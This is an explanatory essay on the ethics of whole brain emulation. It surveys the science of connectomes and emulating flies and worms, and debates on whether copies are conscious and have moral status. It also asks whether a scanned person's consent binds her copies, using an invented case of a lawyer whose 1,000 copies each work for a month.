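# Consent and the welfare of copies: may a person's emulation be made to serve others without agreement?

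## What is a copy of a person, and who is affected by its use?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. A laboratory would measure the person's brain in enough detail to build a working model of it. Once running, the model would think and act as that person would, with the same memories, skills and attachments. Nobody has done this for a human being, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, acknowledge that detailed emulations of the human brain may not be feasible for decades, if ever. An emulation might have interests of its own, but it would also be a file that whoever held it could duplicate and put to work.

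The *original* is the person who is scanned. The *scan* is stored data, which does not run or experience anything. A *copy* is any running emulation started from the scan or from another copy. The *holder* is the person, firm or state that controls the scan and the computers that run the copies.

### Scan, model, run

Scanning would involve measuring the brain's activity and then its structure, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). While the subject is alive, instruments record which neurons fire, when, and in response to what. The laboratory then fixes the brain with chemicals, removes it, cuts it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and images them with an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve fibre from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*,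 a map of which neurons connect to which.

Zanichelli and colleagues call this mapping "inherently destructive". Synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other, are so small that only methods that work on dead tissue can show them. Scanners that leave a patient unharmed, such as functional MRI, cannot pick out even a single neuron. With anything like today's tools, the original would be dead before the first copy started. A harmless scan is a further assumption beyond emulation itself, and it matters morally because it would leave the original alive to take payment, object or go to court.

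In the second step, modellers turn the map into a working model by giving each neuron an equation. The simplest kind adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold, while more detailed kinds track the movement of ions through the cell's membrane. Each synapse also needs a strength and a rule for how learning changes it. A connectome supplies few of these numbers, so modellers fit them to the recorded activity or, where they have no recordings, estimate them. In the third step, a computer runs the model, feeding it sights, sounds and bodily signals from a robot or virtual body and turning its outputs into movement or speech.

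The first attempt to copy a person would probably not go smoothly. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the pooled scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma goes through the computational equivalent of millions of years of disordered processing, some of it resembling dreams or psychosis, before she can think coherently. She is a blend rather than a copy of one person, but a company would have to do much the same tinkering to get such a copy to work, and some of the broken versions might be able to suffer.

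### Emulation and imitation

A chatbot trained on a person's writings can sound like that person without reproducing anything of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, using terms from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs by any means, while an *emulation* matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail.

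One example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

A model can meet this definition of an emulation and still be a poor likeness, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity that researchers would have to measure against the living brain. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or hormones and the non-neuronal cells called glia may matter too.

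Using an imitation can still wrong the person it imitates, by exploiting her name or exposing her secrets. The imitation may even merit concern in its own right, as Bradley and Saad argue some future systems descended from language models could. But it lacks the causal structure of her mind, so it gives no reason to think that anything like her is doing the work.

### How far the science has got

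The nematode worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its first wiring map in 1986, but forty years later nobody has fully emulated it. The leading model reproduces some sensing and a realistic zigzag crawl, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one behavioural regime, not a complete digital twin. An experiment in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues helps to explain the delay. Researchers activated worm neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some travel outside the synapses.

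The fruit fly maps are much larger. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues had already built a computer simulation based on an earlier map of a female fly's brain. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that the simulation used little besides the map. It gave every neuron the same parameters and scaled every connection by one constant, found by trial and error. Even so, it recovered parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming.

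In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, made a much bigger claim. It announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a virtual insect walking, grooming and eating. The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. The company had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of fly vision and an existing virtual body. Its engineers set by hand how strongly a few neurons steered the body, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. Visual signals had little influence on behaviour, and hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing. Shiu conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

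A rebuttal appeared within weeks. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained a network between the two by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The fly walked, so a fly-like walk is poor evidence that the brain model behind it is a fly's. In public reviews of the team's paper, *The digital sphinx*, reviewers accepted the warning but criticized the experiment. The team had not run the obvious control, a randomly wired network in place of the worm's. One reviewer also pointed out that worm circuits generate their own rhythms, which the training might have used.

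A program that talks enough like a person to convince her husband might be an emulation, or it might be a good imitation with some brain-derived parts, and conversation alone would not settle which. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field lacks standard tests, and Carboncopies, a non-profit devoted to brain emulation, called for agreed success criteria after Eon's announcement. A firm could profit from the confusion by selling an imitation as a copy, or by describing a copy as mere software to avoid any obligations to it.

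Emulating a mammal is much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons, and current projects aim at ten cubic millimetres. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging the whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading a further $7–21 billion. The proofreading estimate may already be too high, since better software has left fewer errors for people to correct. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain say that modelling all 86 billion neurons "remains out of reach". Bradley and Saad add that AI could automate much of the research and bring emulation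 sooner than current progress suggests, so any predicted date is uncertain. Because no one has yet built a human copy, all claims about such copies are hypothetical.

### What software allows

The holder of a person's scan could do things to a copy that no employer can do to an employee. Most importantly, they could duplicate it. Bradley and Saad expect emulations to cost vastly more to develop than to run, which would make them a source of cheap labour. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out what an economy of such workers might look like.

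Whether copies are cheap depends on hardware, though. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of the mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate a human brain would need roughly 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, and human neurons may well need more. The most memory on a single graphics processor in 2025 was 288 gigabytes, so one copy would fill between 4,500 and 9,000 such processors. A thousand copies at low cost would therefore require much cheaper memory, as well as a solution to the biology.

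The holder could also change a copy's speed. Bradley and Saad cite a simulation of a human-scale cerebellum that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled, but better machines could run a copy faster than real time, so that it lived through a month in a weekend. A holder could pause a copy and resume it years later, and the copy would notice only that the date had changed. A *reset* would return the copy to an earlier saved state and remove everything it had since learned or felt. Editing would alter the model itself, perhaps to make the copy calmer or keener on its work. A thief who took the file could make any number of copies, while the previous holder might still have the file and not notice the theft.

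The fly connectome is a small, harmless example of what can happen to a file once it is public. Google and its partners released the male map openly, and within five days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, programmers were training it to play the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Others used it to trade cryptocurrency. Mineault stresses that nobody has uploaded a fly, that these programs are not conscious, and that many of the demonstrations owe more to added training than to the connectome. The programmers did not need to ask the scientists who made the map, who had no part in choosing these uses.

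### Ana and her thousand copies

In this invented case, a clinic scans the brain of Ana, a contract lawyer, without injuring her. A firm starts 1,000 copies from the scan. Each copy drafts and checks contracts for what it experiences as one month, and then the firm deletes it. The firm pays Ana $1 million.

A thousand months is a little over 83 years of full-time work, or about two careers. The fee comes to $1,000 for each month of a lawyer's work, and the copies who do the work receive none of it. Each copy starts with Ana's memories up to the scan, including the memory of signing a contract if she signed one. After that, the copies *diverge* from her and from one another as their experiences differ.

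The arrangement touches more people than the two who signed:

- Ana, the *original*, goes home with the money. Her memories, her professional reputation and her private life remain in a file on someone else's computers.
- Each *copy* has one month. It is a *short-lived copy*, started for a task and ended when the task is done.
- The *other copies* have a stake in how the firm treats any one of them. If the firm finds out from the first copy which arguments make Ana work late, it can use them on the remaining 999.
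- The firm is the *holder*. It decides what the copies do, how fast they run and when they stop, and if it goes bankrupt the scan may pass to a creditor whom Ana has never met.
- *Third parties* signed nothing. Ana's husband has one wife, and a thousand copies remember marrying him. Her clients told their secrets to one lawyer. Other contract lawyers face a sudden supply of competitors at a price they cannot match.

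The case raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Did Ana agree, knowing what the firm would do with her scan? Did the copies agree, or do they only remember agreeing? How do the copies fare during their month and when it ends?

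## Does a copy have interests of its own, and do a thousand copies count a thousand times?

Asking how Ana's copies fare during their month assumes that they can fare well or badly, which a spreadsheet cannot. A being has *moral status* if its interests matter for its own sake, regardless of its use to others. Ana has moral status. Whether her copies do depends partly on the ethical question of which differences between beings justify treating them differently. It also depends on whether a running emulation would feel anything, which nobody knows how to check.

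### Looking for a relevant difference

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue from two premises:

- If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must justify it.
- Some possible artificial beings would not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.

It follows that some possible artificial beings would deserve about as much consideration as human beings do.

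Denying the first premise would make ethics arbitrary. People who reject racism already rely on that premise when they ask what skin colour has to do with how much someone matters. Schwitzgebel and Garza would likewise ask anyone who ranks humans above machines to name the difference and explain why it counts.

Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social differences matter to moral status. Kantians care most about the ability to reason, and utilitarians about pleasure and pain, but Schwitzgebel and Garza claim that no influential modern secular theory allows two beings to differ in moral status if they are alike in every psychological and social respect. A religious believer might answer that only human beings have souls. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply, following Alan Turing, that a god who gives souls to humans might also give one to the right sort of machine, though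 it is hard to see what evidence would settle that.

The conclusion is deliberately weak, since it concerns some possible artificial being and not emulations in particular. But an emulation is a strong candidate, because its makers would be trying to reproduce a human mind, including its moods and attachments. Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue by small steps. A woman with an artificial leg matters as much as she did before. She would matter just as much if surgeons replaced a damaged part of her brain with an artificial part that played exactly the same role in her thoughts and feelings. They could repeat the operation until none of her original brain remained, and she would not have lost any rights at any point.

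In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose two principles about beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Under the *Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination*, two such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under the *Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination*, they have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways. Under these principles, the firm could not excuse its treatment of a copy on the grounds that the copy runs on a computer or was created from a file rather than born.

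Bostrom and Shulman allow for exceptions. On some theories a being's relationships affect its status, and a copy of Ana has few. It has no passport, and perhaps no relative who knows that it exists. But Mary Ann Warren, the philosopher they cite for this view, uses relationships to raise the status of pets and babies, whose capacities alone would give them less, and an adult mind does not need relationships to qualify. Shelly Kagan gives weight to what a being could easily have been, and uses this to explain why a severely disabled human matters more than an animal with similar faculties. This does not lower the status of a faithful copy either, since it would have ordinary adult faculties.

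Beings with equal moral status may still be treated differently. A doctor with one dose of a medicine may give it to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more, though both matter equally. Bostrom and Shulman think a society might likewise limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies without denying their moral status.

However, each principle applies only to beings with the same conscious experience, so someone who thinks that emulations feel nothing can accept both principles and still let the firm do as it likes.

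### Would a copy feel anything?

Functionalists hold that a system is conscious because of how its parts affect one another, so a computer whose parts interact in the same way as a brain's would be conscious too. Biological theorists hold that consciousness needs living tissue. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, sides with the functionalists. He admits that nobody has any idea how silicon could be conscious, but he points out that the same is true of neurons, so our ignorance is no reason to favour the brain over silicon.

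Chalmers (1995) makes his main argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* by imagining a brain replaced bit by bit. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) A man with a throbbing headache is at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow. Surgeons replace his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, until only chips remain. The final system, which Chalmers calls Robot, therefore behaves exactly as the man would have. If Robot feels nothing, the man's experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way.

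Chalmers finds it simpler and much more plausible that the man's experience never went away, and that Robot is conscious, than that the experience vanished suddenly or faded. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a chip ended all of it, and swapping the two back and forth would turn his experience of the game on and off. Chalmers knows of no such jump in any law of nature. If it faded, then someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees pale pink uniforms and feels a faint twinge in his head while insisting that the uniforms are bright red and his head is pounding. Joe is alert and reasons as well as ever, yet he is wrong about everything he feels. Some blind patients do believe that they can see, but their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired.

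Robot might still have different experiences, seeing blue where the man sees red. Chalmers argues against this by imagining a chip circuit fitted beside one of the man's neural circuits, with a switch between them. If chips and neurons gave different experiences, flicking the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, to him. Yet he would notice no change, because his thoughts would run exactly as before. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, and if he is right, a copy's headaches would hurt the way Ana's do.

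An emulation uses one processor to compute the states of many simulated neurons in turn, instead of a separate chip for each neuron. Chalmers extends the argument to cover this. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny clerk who follows its rules, then having each clerk take on more neurons and keep written records of their states, until one clerk does everything. He argues that if the pattern of causes survives each step, so does the experience, which belongs to the whole system and not to the clerk.

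In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) had already used such a clerk to argue the opposite. He imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some symbols to others. He answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker, but he does not understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. When critics said that the room as a whole understood, he replied that he could memorize the rules, work outdoors and still understand no Chinese.

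*Objections and Responses*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, quotes Searle's reply that simulating a Chinese speaker's neurons reproduces only the "formal structure" of their firing and leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states. He accepted that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think, but he argued that no program gets those powers just by describing neurons accurately. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm leaves nothing wet, but says that a simulated computer really does compute. He thinks that a simulated brain would likewise really be conscious, which Searle denies.

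The philosopher Ned Block had a different worry about functionalism. In his example, as Chalmers reports it, the people of China play the part of neurons in one enormous brain, and it seems bizarre that this would produce a further mind. Chalmers answers that it seems just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to produce a mind, yet they do.

In another version of Searle's replacement story, the patient goes blind but hears his own voice say that he sees something red. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to occur somewhere in his brain, yet every part of his brain is doing what it did before.

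Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, offers a reply that does not require Joe to be mistaken about anything. Suppose that having a certain experience is having a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, much as being water is being liquid H2O. The chips preserve the pattern, but as they replace more of the brain, it becomes less clear that the thing with the pattern counts as a brain. Halfway through, there is no fact about whether Joe has the original man's vivid experience, just as there may be no fact about whether someone with thinning hair is bald. Joe definitely does not have a dimmer experience, so he is not seeing pink while claiming to see red, and no single chip takes him from definitely conscious to definitely not conscious.

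Mogensen concedes that his assumptions about vagueness and about whole-brain patterns are controversial. He also reports Block's 2023 objection to Chalmers, who calls Joe healthy because Joe's brain functions just as the original man's did. Block objects that if Joe's beliefs about his own experience are all false, something has gone wrong with his introspection, and that defining health so that this doesn't count as unhealthy begs the question.

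This means a biological theorist can keep her view without believing in anyone as strange as Joe, but it doesn't show that emulations would feel nothing. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only a system that reproduces everything in the brain that affects behaviour, and an early commercial emulation might not. One of Bostrom and Shulman's propositions is that a sufficiently faithful human emulation would be conscious. The economist Bryan Caplan denies this, and neither side has a measurement to support its view.

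### Acting under doubt

A copy of Ana would say that she was conscious, but that is weak evidence, because Robot would say the same whether or not it felt anything. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap on brain emulation, is more hopeful. He said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that asking an emulation whether it was in pain would at last yield some relevant information. An unexpected answer, such as a report that colours had vanished, certainly would.

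In the meantime, Sandberg (2014) advises caution, proposing a principle of analogy for virtual animals in *Ethics of brain emulations*. As BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes it, one should assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An experimenter who would not pinch a mouse's tail should not pinch the simulated tail either. Sandberg extended this advice to people, telling Live Science that the suffering of a human emulation is as bad as the suffering of a human, and that even those with doubts should assume that emulated people have feelings and rights.

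Whether to follow this advice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the firm could give Ana's thousand copies rest and reasonable hours for an extra $100 of computing each. It would waste $100,000 if the copies feel nothing, but spare a thousand people a wretched month if they feel what Ana would feel. If we assume, only for illustration, a 20% chance that they are conscious, the firm would pay $500 for each month of someone's life that it could expect to improve. That seems cheap, especially for a firm that has just paid Ana $1 million.

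Precautions that cost more are harder to justify. A hospital that turned away living patients so it could spend its budget on running copies would be taking from people who certainly feel to help beings that may not. A careful person could also treat copies as if they suffer but refuse to let a laboratory destroy her brain to emulate it, because she would lose everything if emulations are not conscious. Even Chalmers, who expects that they would be conscious, says he would hesitate before a destructive scan because he is unsure that the result would be him.

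Schwitzgebel and Garza would avoid the gamble by not creating artificial beings of unclear moral status. Strictly applied, this policy would stop the firm from starting even one copy. It would also stop anyone from gathering the evidence that Sandberg wants, so the doubt might never go away.

### Why a copy's interests are not the original's

A conscious copy of Ana may have interests that differ from hers. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose scan leaves him unharmed, so that there is a biological BioDave and a DigiDave running on a computer. Chalmers thinks DigiDave presumably has some rights, but that it is natural to suppose BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends. He uses the case to ask which of them is Dave. Whatever the answer, the two would still have a practical conflict over property, because both remember buying the same house. Sandberg wonders whether copies should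 start with equal shares of the original's property, and what would happen to a marriage.

A copy of Ana wakes up remembering a home, savings and a husband who expects her for dinner, but another woman now has all three. The copy loves the husband as much as Ana does and may badly want to ring him. If a thousand copies each asked for one evening with him, meeting their requests would take nearly three years.

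A copy of Ana might be glad of the fee because it cares about her household, as a parent working abroad is glad to send money home. But the copy cannot spend the money, and Ana does not feel its boredom. If the work becomes unbearable on the tenth day, the copy wants to stop, while Ana wants it to finish the month so that the firm doesn't ask for a refund. Their shared memories make the conflict worse, because the copy remembers the life it is missing.

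Schwitzgebel and Garza mention a suggestion by the philosopher Christopher Grau that AIs built for duplication might have a weaker sense of where one self ends and the next begins. An ethics that readily sacrificed one for another might suit such beings, but it would not suit a copy of Ana, whose sense of self formed over decades when there was only one of her.

Each copy's pain or pleasure is its own, but the copies still share some interests. Ana and her copies all want to protect her clients' secrets and her professional name, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related digital minds might share rights in things like reputation and intellectual property.

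### One mind, run twice

Suppose a holder runs the same copy on two computers and feeds both the same inputs, so that the two runs match thought for thought. Bostrom asks how many experiences there are in *Quantity of experience* (2006). Under *Duplication*, there are two streams of experience that feel the same. Under *Unification*, there is one stream, and the second computer adds nothing. How many people there are is a separate question, since one person might conceivably have two identical streams at once.

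Bostrom argues for Duplication on ethical grounds, using the example of someone about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make it. He finds it far-fetched that torturing someone would become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere. The problem gets much worse if the universe is infinite, as he thinks the cosmological data suggest. Chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could add pain or pleasure to the world.

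Unification would also undermine science in such a universe. Bostrom's example is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvins. Nearly everyone who measures it gets 2.7, and a few people with faulty instruments get 3.1. A scientist can learn something from her own reading because accurate readings are far more common than wrong ones. But if Unification is true, each possible experience occurs only once, however many brains have it. Experiences of reading 3.1 would then be as common as experiences of reading 2.7, and she could learn nothing from her reading.

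Bostrom's remaining argument appeals to intuition. Under Unification, a woman's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34 because a brain in a distant galaxy reached the next state first.

Bostrom argues that Duplication and Unification get part of their meaning from what they imply about ethics and evidence, and that without such implications the dispute might be merely verbal. That seems a reasonable defence against the worry that he is deciding what exists by what would be convenient for ethics, though it will not persuade someone who thinks there is a plain fact about how many experiences there are. The only explicit discussion he found in the literature was by Arnold Zuboff, who favoured Unification. Zuboff imagined surgeons exchanging two identical brains piece by piece until each lay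 where the other had been. If one of those brains was yours, you ended up on the other side of the table without ever crossing it, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this may be a puzzle about personal identity, but that at every moment there were two brains and two streams of experience.

Duplication needs a rule for counting computers. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a machine lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down each wire changes nothing, because current could still cross the line to bypass a blockage. Once insulation separates the halves, they would run differently if they received different inputs, so he counts two computers and two minds. The rule could matter to a holder that runs every calculation twice to catch errors. There is one mind if paired components pool their results at each tiny step, but two if separate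 machines each run a copy's whole month and compare the contracts at the end.

Bostrom accepts that a computer with parts so unreliable that it completes the program only by luck might produce, say, 0.85 of a stream of experience. He thinks this also weakens Chalmers's argument about Joe, whose experience could shrink in quantity without becoming less vivid, so he would have nothing to notice. Mogensen objects that if Robot feels nothing, the quantity must still reach zero, so experience that stays vivid until the last step would disappear suddenly.

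### Is a repeated life worth as much?

A second run of the same emulation might contain a second stream of experience and still matter less than the first. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, isolates this possibility with a thought experiment. Alice, Bob and many others are dying at 21 of a disease that has spared their brains, and there is just time to scan them. The operators can then run the same life of Alice *N* times, or the lives of *N* different people once each. All the lives are equally good, and the emulations live in rich simulated worlds, never affect anything outside and never learn of one another.

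Kent thinks it makes no difference whether the runs happen side by side or one after another, provided that each one finishes. Choosing between *N* runs of Alice's life and *N* different lives is harder. If each life has value *V*, both options are worth *N* × *V*, and repeating Alice is probably cheaper because it takes only one scan. Kent sets two intuitions against this arithmetic. *Replication futility* is the view that further runs of Alice's life add nothing. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker view that *N* runs of Alice are worth less than *N* different lives.

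Kent finds it hard to reject the idea that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. It also seems unfair to him to give Alice *N* lives and everyone else none. He admits that the usual reason for diminishing value does not apply to copies. An eleventh orange pleases us less than the first because we have already had ten, but no Alice remembers the other Alices' lives.

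All the lives in Kent's example are good, and the intuition looks much weaker when they are bad. Variety is a reason to prefer a new good thing to a repeat of an old one, but not a reason to mind a second torture less than the first. If the operators knew that Alice's emulated life would be agony, few people would say they might as well run it a billion times after running it once. So a firm could not rely on Kent's intuition to excuse making its copies miserable.

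Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss another way a copy might count for less. One being splits into five, and ten minutes later one of the five dies. This seems less tragic than the death of a unique being, though they are unsure how much follows from that. Presumably the loss is smaller because the other four still know and care about almost everything the dead one did. But if the dead one had spent those ten minutes in pain, the existence of the other four would not have reduced its pain.

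### Ana's thousand months

If Ana's copies are conscious, their 83 years of work are also 83 years of experience. In Bostrom and Shulman's view, subjective time depends on the amount of computation, so running the copies faster would not reduce the total.

The total measures the amount of experience, not its quality. If the copies enjoy their work, it is 83 years of enjoyment. If they find it dreary, it is 83 dreary years, but each copy endures only one dreary month, as many employees do. Some people will refuse to add up small burdens on separate individuals. As Kent observes, few people are strict utilitarians, though most think that two deaths are roughly twice as bad as one. Adding up the burdens is harder to resist when each copy's month is seriously bad.

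At a 20% credence that emulations are conscious, the firm's order produces about 17 person-years of experience in expectation. But the copies are all the same kind of thing, so presumably either all of them are conscious or none is. The firm therefore has a one-in-five chance of creating 83 years of experience and a four-in-five chance of creating none. Scale matters even to a sceptic who puts the chance of consciousness at one in a thousand, because a thousand copies would still produce a month of human experience in expectation.

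If every copy counts in full, a holder could multiply the claims on everyone else's resources just by starting more copies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses fast, exact reproduction as a way for digital minds to acquire extreme moral claims. This possibility is a good reason to control who may start copies, but it doesn't justify caring less about the ones already running.

Unification would barely reduce the total. It merges only streams that match exactly, and the firm has no reason to pay for exact matches, because a thousand identical months would yield the same contracts a thousand times. The copies might have identical experiences while they all watch the same introduction. But once one opens a lease and another opens a loan agreement, their experiences differ, and there are two streams on either theory. If the introduction lasted an hour, Unification would remove 999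 hours from a total of about 730,000. It would make much difference only in unusual cases, such as an engineer replaying one painful hour a hundred times to find a software fault.

Kent's argument also applies to copies that are not exactly alike. If a second, identical life adds nothing, then a second life that differs only by a brief glitch in the colour of one pixel can hardly add much. Someone who accepts replication futility could therefore say that Ana's copies, with the same past and the same job, are too alike to count a thousand times.

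But Kent has no measure of how similar lives must be before they count for less, and he sees the danger that such a measure might discount living people with similar lives. He suggests that any sensible measure could treat all present-day human lives as far too different to be discounted. If two sisters both spent a miserable March checking leases in the same office, their months would be fairly similar, but their employer could not excuse the second sister's misery by pointing to the first's. Ana's copies share more of their past than sisters do, but the firm is answerable for their month of work, during which they read different contracts and have different thoughts about them.

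## Does the original's agreement bind the copy?

Suppose Ana signed a contract with the firm the day before her scan. She agreed that each copy would work for a month, that the firm would then delete it, and that the whole fee would go to her. Every copy wakes up remembering the terms, the thought of paying off the mortgage, and the act of signing. If a copy complains on its tenth day, the firm can show it the signed contract.

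That is a good argument. People often regret their promises, but we still expect them to be kept. If Ana had agreed in February to spend March on a dull job, she could not back out on 10 March just because she no longer felt like it. The copy is no further from the signing than she would be. It has the same character and cares about the same household, nobody tricked it, and the firm has bought computing time relying on its promise.

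Near the end of *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper mostly about whom to scan first, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy imagine an emulation that stops working because it no longer sees the value of the project. They ask whether it must fulfil a contract that it "had no part in signing", but leave the question open. A copy of Ana might object to their wording, since it remembers signing.

### What the memory proves

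The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes Joseph Butler's 1736 objection that memory cannot make someone the same person as before, because people can remember only what already happened to them. Later philosophers avoided this objection by defining *quasi-memory*. A person quasi-remembers an event if it happened to somebody and caused her present memory of it in the right way. A copy quasi-remembers signing the agreement, but this shows only that somebody signed it. A volunteer who received another person's memory of walking in Antarctica would not become that person, and a firm could not bind a stranger to a contract by giving her a memory of signing it.

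A copy shares far more with Ana than one memory. It also has her intentions, beliefs and character, so it has a serious claim to be the woman who signed. But 999 other copies and the original, who went home, have the same claim.

Memory also runs in only one direction. In *Asymmetric personal identity*, Sider (2018) imagines Mitty, who leads a dull suburban life by day and fights crime every night. At night he remembers his days perfectly, but by day he remembers nothing of the nights. Sider thinks the night-time Mitty can truly say that he lived a boring life earlier, because he remembers it and can regret what he did. But the daytime Mitty would be wrong to say that he will fight crime tonight. He dreams of fighting crime, yet his exploits at night do him no good. He cannot look forward to them or plan them, and they form no part of the story he would tell of his life.

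Each copy remembers Ana's life, but Ana will never remember the copy's work. So a copy might truly say "I signed" even though Ana could not truly have said "I will do the work". This matters because people consent to things that have yet to happen. A woman who agrees to an operation accepts something she expects to go through herself. If Ana expected to go home with the money, she did not accept a month of drafting for herself, even if the copies remember signing.

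Sider does not claim that copying works like this, but he reports that the philosopher David Velleman comes closer to claiming it. Velleman argues that someone about to split in two cannot anticipate either successor's experiences from the inside, because she would first have to stipulate which successor she was imagining. Sider doubts this, at least for people who have split many times before.

### Who signed?

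Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and their theories give different answers about Ana's copies. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism. A copy is not an organism, so on this view it is not Ana and did not sign her agreement. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* applies animalism to a dying patient who uploads his mind, and concludes that he dies of his illness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that animalism has trouble with transplants. If surgeons moved a criminal's cerebrum into another body, most people would say that the criminal went with it. An animalist has to say that the criminal stayed in the original body, unconscious, and that the man who remembers the crime is someone else who wrongly believes he committed it.

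Psychological theories hold that a person continues through overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. The standard version also requires that only one later person be at the end of such a chain. Practical Ethics explains that without this *no-branching rule*, two successors could each be the same person as the patient. They would then be the same person as each other, so one could not die while the other lived.

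Applied strictly, the rule has an absurd result in Ana's case. Because she has 1,001 continuers, nobody after the scan is Ana, so even the woman who goes home has no right to the fee. A defender could reply that Ana is her closest continuer, the woman with her body, but on either version no copy is the person who signed the agreement.

David Lewis wanted to keep both the psychological theory and the belief that survival means being the same person as someone in the future. Pomona College's course notes *Lewis and multiple occupancy* (1999) summarize his solution, which is that two people already existed before a split and shared their earlier life, as two roads may share a stretch before a fork. On this view, 1,001 people sat in Ana's chair and signed with the same hand. The obvious objection is that this counts too many people, since there seemed to be only one woman in the room.

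Michael Cerullo, who has written specifically about uploading, drops the no-branching rule. On his view, called *branching identity*, a stream of consciousness can continue in several successors at once if each has at least half of the earlier person's psychological structure. Ana and all her copies easily pass that test.

Derek Parfit took a more radical position. According to Sider, he thought that a person who divides ceases to exist, but that this is not bad for her in the way that death is, because each successor preserves what was important to her. Identity is therefore not what matters. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had already compared a person to a nation. Whether England survived the Norman Conquest depends on how far its people and institutions carried on, and someone who knows those facts has nothing more to learn about whether it survived. The important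 relation between a person now and a person later is psychological *connectedness*, which comes in degrees because it depends on the number and strength of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention.

| View | Did the copy sign? | Whom can Ana's signature bind? | Awkward result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animalist | No | Ana alone | A promisor escapes her promises if surgeons move her cerebrum to a new body |
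| Psychological, no branching | Only if it is the sole continuer | One copy after a fatal scan, but none of Ana's thousand | Starting a second copy releases the first |
| Lewis: several people shared the earlier life | Yes, along with 1,000 others | Every copy | The number of people who signed depends on how many copies the firm later starts |
| Cerullo: identity can branch | Yes, as one continuation of the signer | Every copy | The copies all continue Ana but differ from one another |
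| Identity is not what matters | The useful question is how closely it is connected to the signer | Every copy, in proportion to the connection | The obligation weakens as the copy diverges |

The firm needs one of the last three views, but each creates a problem about payment. Even if the copy is Ana, paying Ana counts as paying the copy only if they were still one person after the scan. Lewis thinks they were two people all along, and Cerullo thinks they have become two. A kind of identity that lets 1,001 people count as having signed is too loose to make a payment to one of them a payment to the rest.

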